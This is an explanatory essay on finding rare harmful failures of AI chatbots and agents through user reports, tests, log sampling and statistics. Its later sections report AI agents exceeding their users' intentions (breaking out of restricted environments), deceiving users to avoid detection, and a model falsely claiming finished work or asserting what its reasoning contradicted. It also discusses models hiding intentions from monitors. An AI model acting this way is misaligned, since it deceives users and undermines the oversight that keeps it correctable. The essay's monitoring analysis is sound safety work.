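A hospital could also account for the background rate by asking both stroke patients who arrived late and those who arrived promptly whether they had consulted a chatbot. If 30% of each group had, chatbots would probably not explain much of the delay. If 30% of the late group had but only 10% of the prompt group, the hospital would have good reason to ask for the transcripts, although people with mild or confusing symptoms might be more likely both to consult a chatbot and to arrive late.

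Someone also has to decide in advance when to act. *Accountability for large language models in health care* (Mourão and Juliasse, 2026) proposes rules for a hospital's own triage chatbot. The hospital would log every answer with its model version and review under-triage each month by age, sex and language. It would suspend the chatbot if under-triage exceeded an agreed limit two months in a row, or after a single "sentinel" event, one serious enough to require action by itself. These rules are sensible for a hospital, which can send patients to a nurse while the chatbot is suspended. But the single-event rule would keep a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users suspended almost all the time. For such a product, one confirmed case should trigger an urgent investigation, and the company should suspend the chatbot or make a narrower fix if it can reproduce the failure.

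### Using reports and tests together

Unlike user reports, tests let researchers give two versions of a system the same case on the same day, count every attempt, and find a failure before it reaches a patient. Tests also avoid the gap left in user reports by people who never report a failure because they died or recovered.

Tests of health advice usually leave out the patient. In a trial cited by Mourão and Juliasse, language models working alone identified the relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases, but members of the public using those models did so in less than 34.5%. The models' knowledge was of little use if people described their symptoms badly or didn't understand the answer. A user's report can include those misunderstandings, the eventual diagnosis, and the months of conversation that may have preceded the bad advice.

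A confirmed report can also become a test. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend conversations with scripted patient answers, so that a chatbot can ask questions and researchers can still compare models fairly. Real transcripts, with identifying details removed, would be a good source for those scripts. The tester could begin with what the patient typed, vary the remark that made the chatbot back down, and run the conversation on every new version before release.

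## Rare severe failures

User reports work best when a fault produces many of them, and a rare fault may produce almost none. Suppose a chatbot has 50 million conversations about health each month, and in one of every 100,000 it gives advice that seriously harms someone. That makes 500 failures a month. If 10% of the people harmed connect the harm with the advice, and 2% of those send a report, the company receives one genuine report a month.

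The usual screening rules for drugs require at least three reports. Here three would take three months on average, and the chatbot would have harmed 1,500 people by then. The company might also be unlucky, because reports arrive at random. When the expected number is three, the chance of having received at least three is

1 − e⁻³ × (1 + 3 + 3²/2) ≈ 58%

For a 95% chance, the company would have to wait a little over six months, and in that time the chatbot would harm about 3,150 people. A sequential test would let the company check after every report, but it wouldn't make the reports arrive sooner.

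If the company also receives 20 mistaken reports a month, from people who blame the chatbot for harm it did not cause, the fault raises the average total from 20 to 21. Even without the fault, 44% of months would bring 21 or more reports by chance. The extra reports add up over time, but so does the random variation. After 80 months, the fault would have added 80 reports, and the standard deviation of the number of mistaken reports would be 40. Two standard deviations is a common threshold for taking a difference seriously, so the fault would typically take almost seven years and 40,000 failures to show up in the total. Even this estimate assumes that the average number of mistaken reports never changes and that the company knows it exactly.

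### Which change would help most

With *G* genuine and *M* mistaken reports a month, the total takes about 4*M*/*G*² months to stand out. The table changes one thing at a time:

| What changes | Genuine reports a month | Mistaken reports a month | Failures before three genuine reports are expected | Months until the total stands out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 20 | 1,500 | 80 |
| Twice as many conversations | 2 | 40 | 1,500 | 40 |
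| The chatbot fails twice as often | 2 | 20 | 1,500 | 20 |
| Twice as many victims connect the harm with the advice | 2 | 20 | 750 | 20 |
| Twice as many of those report it | 2 | 20 | 750 | 20 |
| An easier form doubles all reports | 2 | 40 | 750 | 40 |
| The company filters out half the mistaken reports | 1 | 10 | 1,500 | 40 |

A chatbot with more users produces three reports sooner, but only because it harms people faster. One failure in 500 leads to a report, so it harms an average of 1,500 people by the time the third report arrives, however many users it has. That number falls only if more victims recognise the failure or more of those who recognise it report it. Doubling either share has the same effect, but reporting has more room to improve, since it could rise fiftyfold from 2% and recognition only tenfold from 10%.

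Checking transcripts would help even more. A doctor could probably read 21 conversations in an afternoon and discard the reports in which the advice was sound. If the doctor judged them all correctly, the wait would drop, without any extra reports, from 80 months to about three.

One transcript may even be enough if the failures are concentrated in one kind of conversation. Suppose that kind makes up one conversation in 50,000, and the chatbot fails in half of those and never in the others. The overall rate is still one in 100,000, but an engineer who replays the reported conversation will see the failure in about half the attempts. If every conversation carried the same one-in-100,000 risk, a replay would almost certainly not reproduce the failure.

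### The rule of three

The company could also look for failures in a random sample of its logs. If the failure rate is *p*, the chance of finding no failures in *n* conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Finding none makes high rates implausible, and the usual convention is to exclude any rate that would give such a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate still allowed is therefore the solution of

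(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, the company needs 300,000 conversations without a failure to exclude a rate of one in 100,000. One doctor would take about five working years to read them at two minutes each. An AI model could do it much faster, but if it overlooked half the failures, the company would need 600,000 conversations for the same assurance.

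A clean result would also be consistent with nearly 500 failures a month. To rule out more than five a month, the company would need 30 million clean conversations.

Sampling where the failure is likely to occur can save a great deal of work. Suppose 2% of the conversations mention symptoms that need urgent care, and all 500 failures are among them. The rate in that group is one in 2,000, so 6,000 conversations without a failure are enough to rule out a rate that high. Reviewing them would take a doctor about five weeks. But this sample would miss failures elsewhere, such as a dangerous dose in a conversation about vitamins.

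### Estimating rare failures from smaller samples

A developer has no logs of a new model before release, but can test it on conversations with an older one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI takes real ChatGPT conversations, removes the old model's answer and has the new model write another. An AI grader then checks the new answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The predicted rates were typically within a factor of 1.5 of the rates after release, though one was 21 times too low.

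This method can't reliably detect rare failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the detection limit at about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a run of one million conversations.

Kinds of failure that nobody has listed are even harder to find. Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 for new kinds of misaligned behaviour and found none. They assumed their search would catch anything that occurred at least ten times, so the result rules out only behaviours more common than about 2.9 in 100,000. A failure with a rate of one in 100,000 would have occurred about seven times, and the search could easily have missed it.

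*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates from prompts that almost never fail. A model's answers vary, so a prompt that looks safe may produce a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. The researchers estimate this probability *p* for each prompt in a small test, then measure how the highest *p* rises as the number of prompts grows. They found that −ln of the highest *p* tends to shrink by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts.

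For example, suppose the worst of 100 prompts fails once in 10,000 attempts and the worst of 1,000 fails once in 1,000. −ln *p* then drops by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. Two more tenfold increases in the number of prompts, each lowering it by another quarter, bring it to 3.9, so the worst of 100,000 prompts should fail about once in 50 attempts.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth. That is accurate enough for a developer to judge whether to worry. But the method assumes that future prompts will resemble the tested ones, and it relies on the ten worst prompts in the test, so a few unusual ones can distort the forecast. The misuse forecasts covered requests for instructions on making dangerous substances, and the method may work less well for medical advice.

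Another approach, described in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026), is to alter a copy of a model so that it misbehaves more often, then correct for the alteration. Suppose 100 of the copy's 500 answers are harmful, and the original model was 2,000 times less likely to write each of them. The original's failure rate is then 100/500 divided by 2,000, or one in 10,000. In the paper's tests, this technique needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling. It requires a reliable way to judge harm and access to the model's weights, which developers have but regulators usually don't.

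Angell and colleagues also found that the risk of a harmful answer can depend heavily on a request's exact wording. They had another model reword harmful requests in 25 ways without changing the meaning. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 was below one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. This is a good reason for investigators to replay a reported conversation word for word before trying variations.

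Estimates become less reliable as failures become rarer. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studied very small models and events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Some methods searched for inputs that would trigger the event, often found none, and returned an estimate of zero. Another method tended to overestimate. For a severe harm, overestimating is usually the better mistake, because an estimate of zero could lead a developer to stop looking.

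Developers also need realistic examples of a rare failure to fix it, because fixing only artificial examples may leave the real failure in place. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of generating such examples from a small model. Methods that took little computation, such as instructing the model to misbehave, produced examples unlike those that arise naturally. Training the model on natural examples worked better, but the researchers first had to find those examples by sampling the model many times, which such methods are supposed to avoid. As of November 2026, no method they had tested produced realistic examples with little computation.

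### Why new versions restart the count

The company in the example needs about three months to collect three reports, but it may replace the model sooner. The GPT-5.1 conversations that Williams and colleagues sampled run from November 12 to December 9, 2025, and their GPT-5.2 conversations begin two days later. If the company released a new version every month, it would have an 8% chance of collecting three genuine reports about a given version before replacing it.

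Analysts could combine reports from different versions of a model, but a new version may fail at a very different rate. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the rate of extremist content rose almost 18-fold, though only from about 0.1 to 2 in every 100,000 answers. The rate of unsafe help with self-harm barely changed. In 14 of 27 such comparisons between successive versions, the rate changed by less than 1.5-fold. Combining versions is therefore reasonable when looking for a first warning, provided someone then replays the reported conversations on the current model.

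The date of a report is useful even when the model's version is known. In a typical category, the rate varied more while one version was in use than it changed from one version to the next. OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during these periods, which may explain some of the variation.

### When the first failure is a catastrophe

Counting reports can prevent harm only if the early failures are small enough to bear. Suppose an AI agent that helps run a power grid has a fault that could black out a whole region. The first report of the fault might describe the blackout itself, in which case even perfect reporting would not have prevented it.

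A year without such a blackout is less reassuring than it seems. If blackouts happened at random three times a year on average, about one year in twenty would still have none. At the usual 95% confidence level, one clean year therefore can't rule out a rate of almost three a year, which would make a blackout the next year almost certain. A rate of 0.7 a year fits the record much better, but it would still mean about a 50% chance of a blackout the next year.

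### Do near misses give warning?

One reply is that disasters rarely come without warning, because near misses are much more common. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites a hospital study in which less than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm and 82% caused none. It also cites an estimate of up to 300 near misses for every harmful event.

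If that ratio held for the health chatbot, its 500 harmful failures a month would come with 150,000 near misses. Even if each near miss were 300 times less likely to lead to a report, the genuine reports would double from one a month to two.

There is little reason to expect the same ratio for AI, though. The hospital percentages cover only reported incidents, so a ward whose nurses record every small slip will have a lower share of major harm without being any safer. There is hardly any AI data to compare with the hospital figures, and Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for monitoring near misses.

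A more serious criticism is that minor and major accidents often have different causes. A factory can prevent hundreds of sprained ankles without making an explosion any less likely. Tesla owners, for example, complained about phantom braking but may not have noticed the deadlier failures in sun glare and fog. An engineer who worked on the most frequent complaints first would have spent months on the less dangerous fault.

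Near misses are a good warning of accidents when the same mistake can cause either and luck decides which occurs. In 1974 the United crew misunderstood the same clearance as the TWA crew but happened to miss the mountain. A chatbot that tells someone with crushing chest pain to wait until Monday has made a dangerous mistake even if the cause turns out to be a strained muscle. But that person is unlikely to complain, so the company would probably have to find such near misses in its logs.

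### Near misses by AI agents

Near misses are harder to define when an AI agent acts on its own. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) uses the OECD's term "hazard" for an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. Whether harm was plausible depends largely on what prevented it. For example, an agent's attempt to delete a customer database might fail because the company had deliberately denied it permission, which is a safeguard working as intended, or only because the network happened to be down.

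A user may see the same error message in both cases. To tell the cases apart, investigators need the kinds of records that Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping, such as logs of the agent's actions and information about the tools it could use.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has tried to grade how serious such events are. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and scores each for overreach and deception. Overreach is how far an agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended, for example by breaking out of a restricted computing environment (METR, 2026). Deception covers the steps it took to avoid detection, such as lying to the user.

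The scores depend on how much oversight would have been needed to catch or stop the agent. This is a sensible way to define a near miss because it measures how many safeguards remained between the action and serious harm. An agent that evades routine monitoring comes closer to disaster than one that cheats on a task and gives itself away, even if neither hurts anyone. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, takes a similar approach with five levels of warning about loss of control, and places a group of recent agent incidents at Level 2, where Level 0 is normal.

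The METR list is not a representative sample. Eighteen of the 44 cases come from METR's own tests of what models can do, and METR chose them as the most interesting of more than 100 successful attempts at cheating. Another 24 come from public documents, 21 of them from Anthropic's reports on its own models. Anthropic may account for so many only because it publishes more about its models' misbehaviour than other companies do. The remaining two come from companies that asked METR not to name them.

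The agents combined overreach with deception in 25 cases, and in five they took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. None effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents. However, an agent that had erased the evidence would probably not be on the list. METR acknowledges that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to catch or chose not to report.

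### Failures that the system hides

Users can't report errors that a system hides from them, and having more users or a better complaint form doesn't solve this. The 698 incidents that researchers collected from X include only failures that somebody noticed.

Hidden failures need not be rare. The graders used by Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 presented something as true although its own reasoning indicated otherwise in 322 of every 100,000 answers, and claimed to have finished work it had not done in 259 of every 100,000. Both rates are hundreds of times that of the invented medical failure, but a user who sees only a confident answer may have no reason to complain.

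The graders could detect these failures because they could see the model's reasoning, which users and outside researchers usually can't read in full. Williams and colleagues warn that this method may stop working if future models produce less readable reasoning or learn to hide their intentions. The company could then miss the same failures its users miss, even if it has a record of every conversation.
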